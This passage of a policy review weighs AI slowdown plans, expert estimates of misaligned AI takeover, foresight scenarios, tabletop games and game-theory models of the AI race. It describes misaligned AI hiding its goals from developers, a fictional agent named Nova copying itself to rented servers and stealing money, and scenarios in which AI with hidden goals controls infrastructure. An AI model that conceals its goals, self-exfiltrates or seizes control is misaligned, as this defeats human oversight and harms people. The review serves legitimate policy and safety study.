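| S: halt | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison | Not in the comparison | Included under "other" |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. The order of B, C+ and C is much less certain, since only five or ten percentage points separate them.

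### What drives the differences

Longer takeoffs only partly explain the differences in the estimated chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover. Plan C's takeoff is only about five weeks longer than Plan D's, but its estimated chance is 15 percentage points higher. Plan C+ adds nearly five months to Plan C's takeoff but only five points to the chance. Sabotage adds at least another six months and another five points.

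One likely reason is that a company willing to give up any of its lead probably also spends more on safety throughout and pays more attention to warning signs than one that isn't. If so, making a reckless company wait five weeks would gain much less than 15 points.

Plan A's takeoff is six times as long as Plan D's, but Lifland estimates that it would include 5,000 times as much work by safety researchers (a million years rather than 200) and 200,000 times as much safety compute (100 billion H100-equivalent-years rather than 500,000). An H100-equivalent-year is a year's use of the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Most of the increase comes from devoting more people and chips to safety at any one time, so a partial slowdown that leaves safety teams at their old size would miss most of it.

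Kokotajlo gave 80,000 Hours several reasons why a few months would not be enough. A capable misaligned AI could hide its goals until it no longer needed to, so developers can't simply test for the problem and fix it. They would probably have to stop and repeat training runs several times on the way to superintelligence, and these delays would add up. Some safety measures also take time. He expects alignment to need more than a year and doubts that human researchers alone could manage it in a decade. But he thinks a few years might be enough with a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person.

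Plan A pauses at the level of top human experts because AI at that level can speed up alignment research and people may still be able to control it. In Plans C and D, developers have AI of that level only briefly before they build something stronger.

The authors disagree widely about how dangerous Plan C is. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of misaligned takeover at about 70%, Lifland and Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. That range is wider than the gap between Plans A and D in Lifland's table. Lifland's estimate of about half also differs from the 60% risk implied by his table, so even one person's estimates depend on how the question is asked.

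Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagree less about how much Plan C would help. Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 10% chance of avoiding takeover, and Greenblatt gives it 55%. Their figures for Plan C are roughly 30% and 80%, so using up the lead on a short slowdown adds about 20 to 25 percentage points by either person's figures. A person can therefore think a short slowdown is worth having without sharing Kokotajlo's pessimism. The gains are approximate because the figures for the two plans come from different parts of *AI 2040* and use slightly different definitions.

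Avoiding a misaligned takeover does not guarantee a great future. Assuming that no future with a takeover is great, the table implies that 40% of the futures without one are great under Plan D, 50% under Plans C and B, 56% under Plan C+ and 58% under Plan A. Plan B gives developers more time than Plan C+, but its share is lower. The risk of war and the concentration of power in one national project would explain the difference.

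### Does too much have to go right?

One objection to Plan A is that it needs too many unlikely things to happen. AI 2040 itself gives it a 3–15% chance. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Plan A or something like it had a 5–20% chance, and that even then the risk of total catastrophe would be about 15%.

Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects the main criticisms of the plan and answers many of them without endorsing it. Mowshowitz argues that any detailed account of the future, even one that turns out to be correct, contains unlikely events. The response to Covid also showed how quickly a government can adopt measures that had seemed impossible. A good plan should still depend on as few lucky events as possible. Mowshowitz thinks Plan A has some, but limited, room to recover from failures.

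The researcher Richard Ngo, who helped improve drafts of *AI 2040*, complained more specifically that readers can't easily tell which parts of the story are goals and which are there for realism. Larsen replied that a supplement separates them. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to use only part of the plan, because a step that works in the story may depend on another that the authors included as a hope.

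Because a recommendation is meant to change its odds of adoption, low odds are a weak reason to reject it, but they do make it worth asking what happens if the attempt fails. Kokotajlo describes Plans D, C and B as possible fallbacks after failed negotiations. A president who tried for Plan A and failed might therefore still slow US companies for a few months, or might turn to sabotage after a year in which both countries had learned more about each other's data centers.

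According to Mowshowitz, the loudest objection is that superintelligence is not coming soon. He thinks it probably is, but agrees that people who disagree should oppose Plan A. The same applies to any slowdown in the table with major drawbacks, though a slowdown of a month or two would do much less harm if it turned out to be unnecessary.

### Would China agree, and would it cheat?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the United States and China may have no terms that both could accept. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. An agreement that kept the United States far ahead would look to Beijing like containment. Verification wouldn't solve this problem, because it can only show whether a country is keeping to the terms.

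The project's argument that China would agree to a deal relies on China being behind. Alexander writes that China faces the same dangers from AI and is also losing, so it would benefit from an enforced tie. In reply to another critic, an author at the AI Futures Project conceded that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up, or if it didn't realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

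That reply makes a deal hard to time, because a larger American lead means China gains more from a deal and the United States gives up more. A small lead has the opposite effect. Plans C and B would also change the size of the lead before any later talks. Using up the lead under Plan C would make the United States more interested in a deal. Sabotage under Plan B, if successful, would increase China's need for a deal, if it were still willing to negotiate.

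If China signed the deal, it might still run a secret AI project. In a comment on a post by Mowshowitz, a member of the AI 2040 team wrote that such a project would have at least 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the best legal models for its research without being noticed. In AI 2040's model, the secret project has about a 10% chance of reaching the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. Alexander reports that hidden compute would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. These estimates depend on an accurate count of hidden chips, and they could be wrong if someone found a much more efficient way to train AI.

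Another critic asked how countries would settle their disputes under the plan. The AI Futures Project agreed that it had proposed little structure for this and said it would welcome a better proposal. It also argued that open research and the threat to destroy compute would improve on the present situation even if governments handled everything else case by case.

### Any deal decays

The project considers collapse of the agreement far more likely than successful cheating. In the same exchange under Mowshowitz's post, the project's member put the chance of the deal dissolving or weakening significantly by 2040 at about 50%. Alexander cites as precedents the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which lasted for decades until the countries suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Better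 chips and algorithms also make dangerous AI easier to train on hardware that nobody is watching.

AI 2040 proposes making quick use of the time the agreement provides. It would keep capabilities rising so that researchers can study stronger models before the agreement fails, and it would make new data centers easy to destroy in case the agreement fails early.

Lifland's 72% estimate partly indicates how much an agreement would help if it collapsed halfway. If the deal has a 50% chance of holding until 2040, and every world in which it holds avoids a takeover, then at least 44% of the worlds in which it breaks down or weakens must also avoid one to reach 72% overall. That is well above the 25% for Plan D and slightly above the 40% for Plan C. The true figure has to be higher, because some deals that hold will fail to prevent a takeover. The estimates are therefore consistent only if a slowdown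 that ends early still leaves people much safer than no slowdown, despite the extra compute that has built up.

The 50% estimate may be optimistic. It covers both deals that weaken slowly and deals that collapse overnight, but it is more plausible for those that weaken slowly. It also relies on rivals destroying the new data centers when the deal ends, even though each would then rather use its own.

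### Starting with domestic regulation

In *AI 2040*, international agreement comes before serious domestic regulation. In August 2026, less than a month after publishing the scenario, the project changed its view of this order. According to Hamamoto, it now thinks it may be good to regulate US companies first and expand the rules into an international agreement later.

It offered four tentative options. The government could temporarily stop companies from improving their frontier models, including those they use only internally. It could reserve shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for transparent safety research. It could allow companies to automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Or it could set a maximum level of risk and have outside assessors enforce it.

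These options are close to Plan C+, which does only slightly better than Plan C in Lifland's table. But the project now expects domestic rules to slow China too. Much Chinese progress builds on American progress, so if US companies slowed down, China would have weaker models to distil and fewer advanced algorithms to copy. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate first and then invite China to match it.

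The project's newer forecasts are another reason to start with domestic measures. In Plan D, an AI better than human researchers arrives in mid-2030. But according to Hamamoto, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that AI had about a 50% chance of automating the whole research process by the end of 2028. The later update by Lifland and colleagues points to an even earlier date. Automation could therefore come before the president in *AI 2040* takes office, and possibly before the monitoring equipment that Plan A needs is ready.

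## Foresight studies and tabletop exercises

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* come from the same small research group, so they largely reflect that group's view of how competitors behave. Foresight studies and tabletop exercises draw on more people. In a foresight study, a team uses a set procedure to develop several contrasting futures and asks outside experts to criticise them. In a tabletop exercise, the players' choices help determine the outcome.

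### How a foresight study arrives at its scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations, a research organisation in Brussels, built its five scenarios with a method called morphological analysis. Analysts list the uncertain factors, give each a few possible values, and go through all the combinations to find the consistent ones.

The Centre listed 25 factors that could change major policy decisions, then kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can at least triple the overall speed of AI research, or whether the leading US developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.

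Nine such questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The Centre narrowed these down by looking for pairs and triplets of answers that did not fit together, since rejecting a single pair removes a quarter of all the sets. For example, it rejected the combination of an escalating US–China rivalry and no automated AI research, because it thought governments would not make AI a national security priority without that automation. It grouped the remaining sets into about ten storylines and revised them with 20 experts from outside the AI industry. It then published five scenarios with two endings each.

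This procedure makes it harder to overlook a possibility, but it still depends on judgement. The Centre found worlds with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse plausible, but left them out because misuse matters more to policymakers. The share of scenarios that end badly therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a bad outcome is. The Centre considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it.

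The choice of questions also affects how slowdowns appear. The only slowdown among the nine questions is a binding agreement among at least 20 countries, including the United States and China. The original 25 factors included a company crossing a danger threshold that should make it pause, but the Centre for Future Generations dropped this factor, partly because it was unsure that the company would stop. A slowdown by one company or one country therefore appears only where the writers chose to include it.

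### Where slowdowns appear in the five scenarios

| Scenario | What slows AI | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A shortage of good training data, then of investment | Society adapts well, or suffers a wave of cybercrime |
| Big AI | Leading companies put products and profit ahead of new capabilities | AI agents displace many workers, or three US companies can overrule governments |
| Diplomacy | A rogue AI incident, and later a US–China ban on releasing stronger models | A licensing treaty, or renewed competition |
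| Arms Race | Cyberattacks, and in one ending a truce | War over Taiwan, or three rival blocs |
| Take-off | Nothing before superintelligence | Material abundance, or AI systems in control |

Deliberate slowdowns for safety matter most in the Diplomacy scenario. In late 2027 an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000, mostly from phishing and cryptocurrency theft, before its developer and the US military shut it down. The US president asks American companies to pause further releases. By mid-2028 work on capabilities has resumed in both the United States and China, but governments have pooled money for alignment research, companies have agreed to share their alignment techniques, and data centers are more secure. The pause helps mainly because governments and companies use it to set up safety work that continues afterwards.

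The second slowdown begins in February 2029, when the most cautious US developer announces that it cannot safely release its newest model. Its filters catch 95% of attempts to get around the model's safeguards, but a single success could help terrorists build a biological weapon. The company asks both governments to ban stronger models, including those that developers use only internally. The governments fear secret projects and have no mature way to detect them, so they restrict public releases, which anyone can observe, and let internal development continue.

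Özcan and colleagues give this release ban two endings. In one, researchers learn to detect and then prevent deception in AI systems, and dozens of countries sign a treaty that licenses advanced AI. In the other, there is no breakthrough, and the ban hinders safety research. Academics and safety institutes outside the United States cannot study the strongest models, so they test their ideas on weaker ones that may be unable to hide deception. In July 2031 the United States allows a limited fleet of AI research agents to start work, and China does the same within days. Since the ban is the same in both endings, most of the difference comes from the assumed breakthrough.

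In Arms Race, China is behind and proposes a pause on military AI in July 2028 as part of a deal over Taiwan. The United States refuses because it cannot verify compliance. A month later, China invades or blockades Taiwan, depending on the ending. In the blockade ending, the threat of nuclear war pushes both countries to pause some military AI programmes. But inspectors struggle to tell ordinary use of a model from covert training, so governments also severely restrict commercial AI. A narrow slowdown can therefore become much broader and more expensive if nobody can verify compliance with it.

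In Take-off, a US company urges the government to slow development, but officials ignore the company. The scenario assumes that nobody will accept a delay that might give a rival a six-month advantage, so it can't be evidence that competition prevents slowdowns.

*AI 2027* also includes a Chinese offer of a pause that the United States turns down. This is weak confirmation, because the two projects were not independent. The Centre for Future Generations consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, among other experts, and used *AI 2027*'s projections as an upper limit for its own compute estimates.

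### Official scenarios to 2030

Governments have commissioned scenarios too, but mostly to prepare for different speeds of progress. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In 2030, AI can do well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days if progress slows, and many professional tasks that take a person a month if it continues. They judge that the evidence up to October 2025 could not rule out any of the four scenarios, and they give no probabilities.

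In the OECD paper, progress stalls or slows because existing techniques reach their limits, with regulation and public opinion only as background influences. The paper therefore describes what a world with slower AI progress might look like, but doesn't examine a decision to slow down. The stall was supposed to begin after 2025, but progress has continued in 2026.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that officials drew up in 2023. For the original set, they combined five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five. The new version scores six uncertainties, including capability, security and global cooperation, from 1 to 5 each.

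AI progress slows after 2028 in two of the new scenarios, both times involuntarily. In Slow Burn, developers run short of compute and specialised data. In Open Frontier, an international conflict disrupts the supply of chips. In both, freely downloadable models get closer to the best private ones. Slow Burn also includes an investment slump that cuts safety research along with everything else, so slower progress gives safety researchers more time only if their funding continues.

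Of the scenarios in this literature, Take-Off most closely resembles a continued race. From 2029 the best AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task, China is close behind the United States, and both countries neglect safety. The AI systems have hidden goals and already control critical infrastructure.

The Government Office for Science leaves UK policy out of all five scenarios so that officials can add a policy and work out what would change. For example, they could add a six-month waiting period for new models to each scenario. In Slow Burn, it would probably have few drawbacks but prevent little harm, because progress is already slow. In Take-Off, it might prevent a great deal of harm, but China could overtake the United States before it ended. Such an exercise can show which assumptions a policy depends on.

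### The view that AI is a normal technology

Some researchers doubt that there is a decisive race. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects arrive over decades as organisations learn to use it. If they are right, having the best model a few months early is worth little, and a country gains more by using AI well.

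Slow Burn comes closest to this view among the UK scenarios. In it, AI writes nearly all code by 2030, but legal liability, unreliability and public opposition limit how much people let it do. AI's economic effect could remain as modest as that of information technology in the 1990s.

In such a world, the strongest arguments on both sides of the debate about slowing down would be much weaker. A developer that paused for three months would lose some sales, but no rival could use those months to gain lasting dominance. The pause would also reduce risk by less, because there would be less risk to begin with.

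The Centre for Future Generations' press release *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* argues that major change is coming whatever happens to AI capabilities, because it occurs in all of the organisation's scenarios. But the organisation's *The future of AI* explains that the scenarios were meant to provoke thought as well as to be plausible, so their agreement proves little. One of the Plateau endings, in which many people see AI as just another tool by 2029, is also fairly close to the normal-technology view.

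The events of 2026 are a better test of the normal-technology view. According to METR figures cited by the Government Office for Science, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This growth alone doesn't refute the view, which is mainly about how quickly people put AI to use. The Office notes that high capability could coexist with low adoption.

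AI companies' own use of AI is harder to reconcile with slow adoption. In 2025 the evidence on whether AI sped up their work was mixed. Hobbs and colleagues cite one trial in which coding assistants made developers 26% faster and another in which they slowed experienced developers by about 20%. By autumn 2026, METR's estimates for Anthropic suggested a large speed-up from AI. An AI developer can use its own model without waiting for customers, regulators or other industries, so slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would do little to delay the automation of AI research.

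Nobody has yet gained a decisive advantage, since the leading developers are still close together. But governments could compete intensely just because they believe such an advantage is possible, even if the winner ends up with only an ordinary one. The Centre for Future Generations excluded a nearly identical case, an escalating rivalry without automated AI research.

### Intelligence Rising: the players and the rules

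In the exercise Intelligence Rising, players make decisions that a written scenario would leave to its author. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games held from September 2020 to July 2024, with almost 200 hours of play in total.

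Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players included staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks, as well as students. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk.

Each turn represents two years. Teams choose their moves without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator then resolves all the moves together. Each team has two policy actions, which can be almost anything from recruiting researchers to blockading Taiwan. It also divides its research capacity between capabilities and safety, and can keep its choices secret.

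Research advances through four levels, the highest of which is "radically transformative AI", which could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll usually helps determine whether it is safe. Several teams often reach this level in the last turn. Each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for the story to end badly.

This last rule makes it less attractive for a leader to slow down alone. Suppose the leader's system has an 80% chance of being safe, and waiting would raise this to 90%. If a follower catches up in the meantime and deploys a system with an 80% chance of being safe, the chance that both are safe is only 72%. Waiting then makes the outcome worse, unless the follower was going to deploy its system anyway.

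### How often players slowed down

No team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of immediate safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Given who was playing, ignorance of the risks probably doesn't explain this. Company teams often spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered, while putting most of their own research into capabilities. As they approached the top level, they hurried to do the missing safety work or tried to get governments to pay for it.

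Teams agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly in only a few games. The facilitator could then secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and cheating was easier if the teams had put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. In one example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance capabilities until safety research is complete, then continues in secret.

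Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that games frequently went better when players stopped before reaching the top level and used the time to verify safety, though they call such caution "perhaps less realistic". They don't say how many games included a pause. The players who paused may also have been the ones who were already cooperating, so the pause may not fully explain the better outcomes.

Some slowdowns resulted from hostile acts. In around a third of the more recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly because of competition for compute, which led to the seizure of Taiwan's chip factories. This set Western companies back significantly, but such disruptions generally slowed AI without stopping it, and they increased mistrust. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to keep it from deploying its AI. A leader that wants time for safety work therefore has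 to worry about sabotage and war as well as being overtaken. Players also often stole models or research secrets, sometimes in the last turn.

### What helped players cooperate

Cooperation usually came about when governments took over companies or formed partnerships with them. Company teams rarely achieved it on their own. It worked best when governments also had an agreement with each other, but secret cheating could still make that agreement collapse.

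Negotiations near the end of a game usually failed, and hasty agreements often led to cheating and then to conflict. Players had the best chance of success when they recognised the danger early, built trust over several years and agreed on strict verification. US elections, held every second turn, made this harder because agreements often suffered when the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican.

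The facilitators also came to think that a successful agreement has to protect the side that loses the race. A government that expects a rival's AI to end its independence has a reason to attack first. If both sides promise to leave each other's system of government in place, the side that is behind has less to fear. But the leader might break that promise once it had the stronger AI, and the facilitators knew of no ready way to prevent this.

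### How much the rules decide

The three facilitators who drew these lessons also designed the game, and written records covered only 17 of the 43 games. Most of the results are therefore recollections of what happened "often" or "in a few games", and they don't support precise rates.

Some findings partly reflect the game's rules. The facilitators report that China can take over its AI companies more easily than the United States can, but they required US teams to pass extra checks when attempting a takeover. Companies regularly outpaced governments, but the game was designed to make this happen unless governments acted early. The designers also made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, to show players that progress could be quick. Real progress later turned out closer to the game's pace than to their forecasts.

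The rules may also explain some of the players' unwillingness to wait. Teams have victory conditions, and a team that holds back in the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit from its caution, whereas a real company would still exist the following year. But the players had no shareholders to satisfy and were unusually aware of AI risk, which should have made waiting easier for them than for a real chief executive.

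The sample also has gaps. About half the games took place in the UK, and none of those listed took place in China. The finding that players on the Chinese team took safety at least as seriously as those on the US team therefore mainly reflects how Western players imagine China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also left out the games from 2023 onwards that used new rules about AI policy. Players who can choose from a list of worked-out policies might slow down more often than players who have to invent their own.

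The AI Futures Project instead used its own exercises as material for the plot of *AI 2027*. Even a single game can help with this by revealing a move that the writers had missed. Measuring what makes people slow down would require similar groups to play the same game with one rule changed, such as how easily a team can cheat without being caught.

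## Game theory on when competitors slow down and when they race

Game theory lets researchers change one assumption while holding the rest fixed, which the tabletop exercises did not. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. The models assume that competitors calculate perfectly, and researchers usually choose the numbers for convenience. Researchers can't use the models to predict what a particular company or government will do, but they can identify what would have to be true for a slowdown to be in its interest.

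### A leader that trades speed for safety

Much of this literature starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

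A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can let the leader win, which is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ, the chance that its own AI then works. The follower gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* × (1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

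With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Raising enmity to 1 with the same lead lowers the safety level to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80%.

At an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead, because it uses the whole lead on precautions and can't take more without falling behind. At an enmity of 0.5, the same lead allows twice as much safety, because the follower also takes some precautions (its safety level is 0.2) and the leader only has to stay ahead of the follower. Halving enmity therefore helps as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology, merging into joint projects or agreeing on common aims.

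They also compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is high, skill matters more to winning than cutting corners does. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | *μ* | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
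|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest in every row when teams know nothing, because each can only weigh the average chance that cutting safety would win it the race. A leader that sees a close rival knows that it has to cut safety. Public knowledge can be the least safe case, but it is safer than private knowledge when enmity and *μ* are both low, as in the last row.

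Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. If teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80%. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and *μ* is high, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

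### Two firms that can respond to each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once. Real developers can slow down, see what a rival does and speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this in a model of when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g*, strictly between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may increase with the distance. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit grows with its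 own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. When racing, both firms always go at full speed. When pacing, a follower goes at full speed, while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safety threshold and then waits until the threshold or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, both advance at speed *g*, so the leader has given up its lead but the follower has slowed down too.

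Whether pacing is an equilibrium depends on three growth rates and the risk. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 30% a year (*α*), its rival's progress at full speed lowers it by 20% a year (*β*), and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. Profits then grow by 10% a year if both firms race, and by 5% if both pace by advancing only as fast as the threshold. Pacing together lowers each firm's profit growth by five percentage points, so it is worthwhile if racing carries more than a 5% annual risk of disaster.

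A leader that slows down alone gives up more. Its own progress adds 15% a year to its profit while the rival's still subtracts 20%, so its profit shrinks by 5% a year instead of growing by 10%. It would accept that 15-point loss only if the risk were above 15% a year, and it is safe only until the rival catches up.

In general, pacing can be an equilibrium when the risk is at least (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), and racing can be one when the risk is at most (1 − *g*) × *α*. In the example, these limits are 5% and 15% a year. Below 5%, the firms won't keep pacing together. Above 15%, racing for ever is no longer an equilibrium. In between, both patterns are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do. (When risk rises with distance above the threshold, the relevant figure is the constant risk that would make racing equally attractive.)

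A numerical example from the paper shows how much the follower's response matters. A firm with a small lead considers staying at the safety threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival never slows down, waiting is worth 0.3396 to the leader, measured against its initial profit, and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, so the leader races. If the rival also slowed down after catching up, waiting would be worth about 0.370. Compared with racing immediately, the same wait lowers the leader's expected profit by about 1.5% in the first case and raises it by about 7% in the second.

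A leader that is already far above the threshold will race even if its rival is willing to pace, because pacing would leave it exposed to danger during a long wait. Firms are more willing to pace when safety research is faster, the risk is higher or they care more about the distant future. But if the risk is zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the distance above it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities.

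These firms count only their own lost profits. At a risk of 4% a year they would race, even though that amounts to about a one in three chance of disaster within ten years. A government that cared about everyone else's losses would want them to slow down long before they wanted to themselves. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they took losses to society into account.

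### Hidden progress

Pacing is stable in the middle range because each firm expects that if it speeds up, its rival will too. Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple threat is enough to sustain pacing when the risk stays below the upper limit. Both firms pace until one departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. This works whenever each firm would rather have both pace than both race.

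The threat is weaker if the rival finds out late. Suppose a firm's progress stays hidden for some time, until it deploys the model. A firm that secretly goes at full speed during that delay gains a lead of (1 − *g*) times the length of the delay. The other firm can't recover the lost ground by racing once it finds out, because both are then going at the same maximum speed.

If the firms in the example above also discount future profits by 15% a year, pacing holds with a delay of up to about a year when the risk of disaster is 6% a year. At a risk of 10%, it holds with a delay of nearly six years, because cheating is more dangerous for the cheater. At 15% or more, it can hold with any delay. But when progress is hidden, joint racing is also an equilibrium at every level of risk.

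Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an evaluator such as METR working inside the company. Knowing only the release date wouldn't be enough for a rival to respond in time. The release ban in the Diplomacy scenario has the same weakness.

An earlier model by the same economists, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is less encouraging. A firm that stops can't start again, and nobody knows what level of technology will trigger disaster. If monitoring is very noisy, a firm that stops can't rely on its rival noticing soon enough to stop too. In some equilibria neither firm ever stops, and disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on trust, by which Fudenberg and Koh mean confidence that the rival is rational. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is moderate, firms might stop immediately or race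 to disaster. If it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Neither side can then rely on the other's promise to wait unless there is a penalty for breaking it. But the comparison holds only for some payoffs.

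*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, models when two sides would race to build superintelligence and when they would wait. If neither builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it safely, that side gains *W* and the other loses *W*. A disaster happens with probability *q*, and each side then loses *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first AI affects the payoffs.

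A side that builds while the other waits has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*) × *W* − *q* × *D*. Building beats waiting only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The table gives the payoffs to one side when *W* is 1 and *D* is 9.

| What this side and the other side do | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
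|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 |
| This side builds, the other waits | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| This side waits, the other builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

With a 5% chance of disaster, building is better whatever the other side does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% chance, building is better only if the other side builds too, so the game is a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone, so each wants to hunt the stag if they trust the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly conclude that rivalry between states is a trust dilemma. They argue that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, the race also makes war and loss of control more likely.

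The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose. Fear of a Chinese victory might lead the United States to build if it expected China to, but if it were sure that China wouldn't, its choice would depend on how the prize compares with the disaster. A commenter on the post objected that leaders may value the prize very highly, for example because they hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death. If winning is as good as disaster is bad, the threshold rises to 50%.

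An agreement is easier to keep in a stag hunt because neither side wants to break it while the other complies. It still needs verification, since each side has to know that the other is waiting. The two sides also have to roughly agree on the danger. If one side puts the chance of disaster at 20% and the other at 5%, the side with the lower estimate will build regardless of what its rival does.

In practice, competitors often choose between speeds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose between normal development and faster development that neglects safety, where exactly one country reaches AGI first. Both tend to accelerate when the benefit of being first outweighs the added risk. When the risk outweighs the benefit, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

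Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that one country's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race. The usual prisoner's dilemma leaves out this effect because it takes the opponent's choice as given. The effect would be especially harmful in a stag hunt, where a rival that would have waited could decide that waiting is too risky once the other country races.

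### When a state gains by pausing

A state that is ahead has different reasons to pause from one that is behind. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model this with four variables. (Two of the authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.)

The first variable, Δ, is the capability gap between the two states. The second, *W*, is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely. The third, *C*, is the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence does to each state. It can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than losing. The last, *σ*, is technological uncertainty. A higher *σ* makes the result depend more on luck and less on the gap or on who races.

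In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses is completely safe, while one that races accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. They base the 15% loosely on expert surveys. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e*<sup>*B*</sup>, where *B* is 0.15/*σ* and *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With *σ* at 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if it is level with its rival. If only the rival races, the state's chance falls to 18%.

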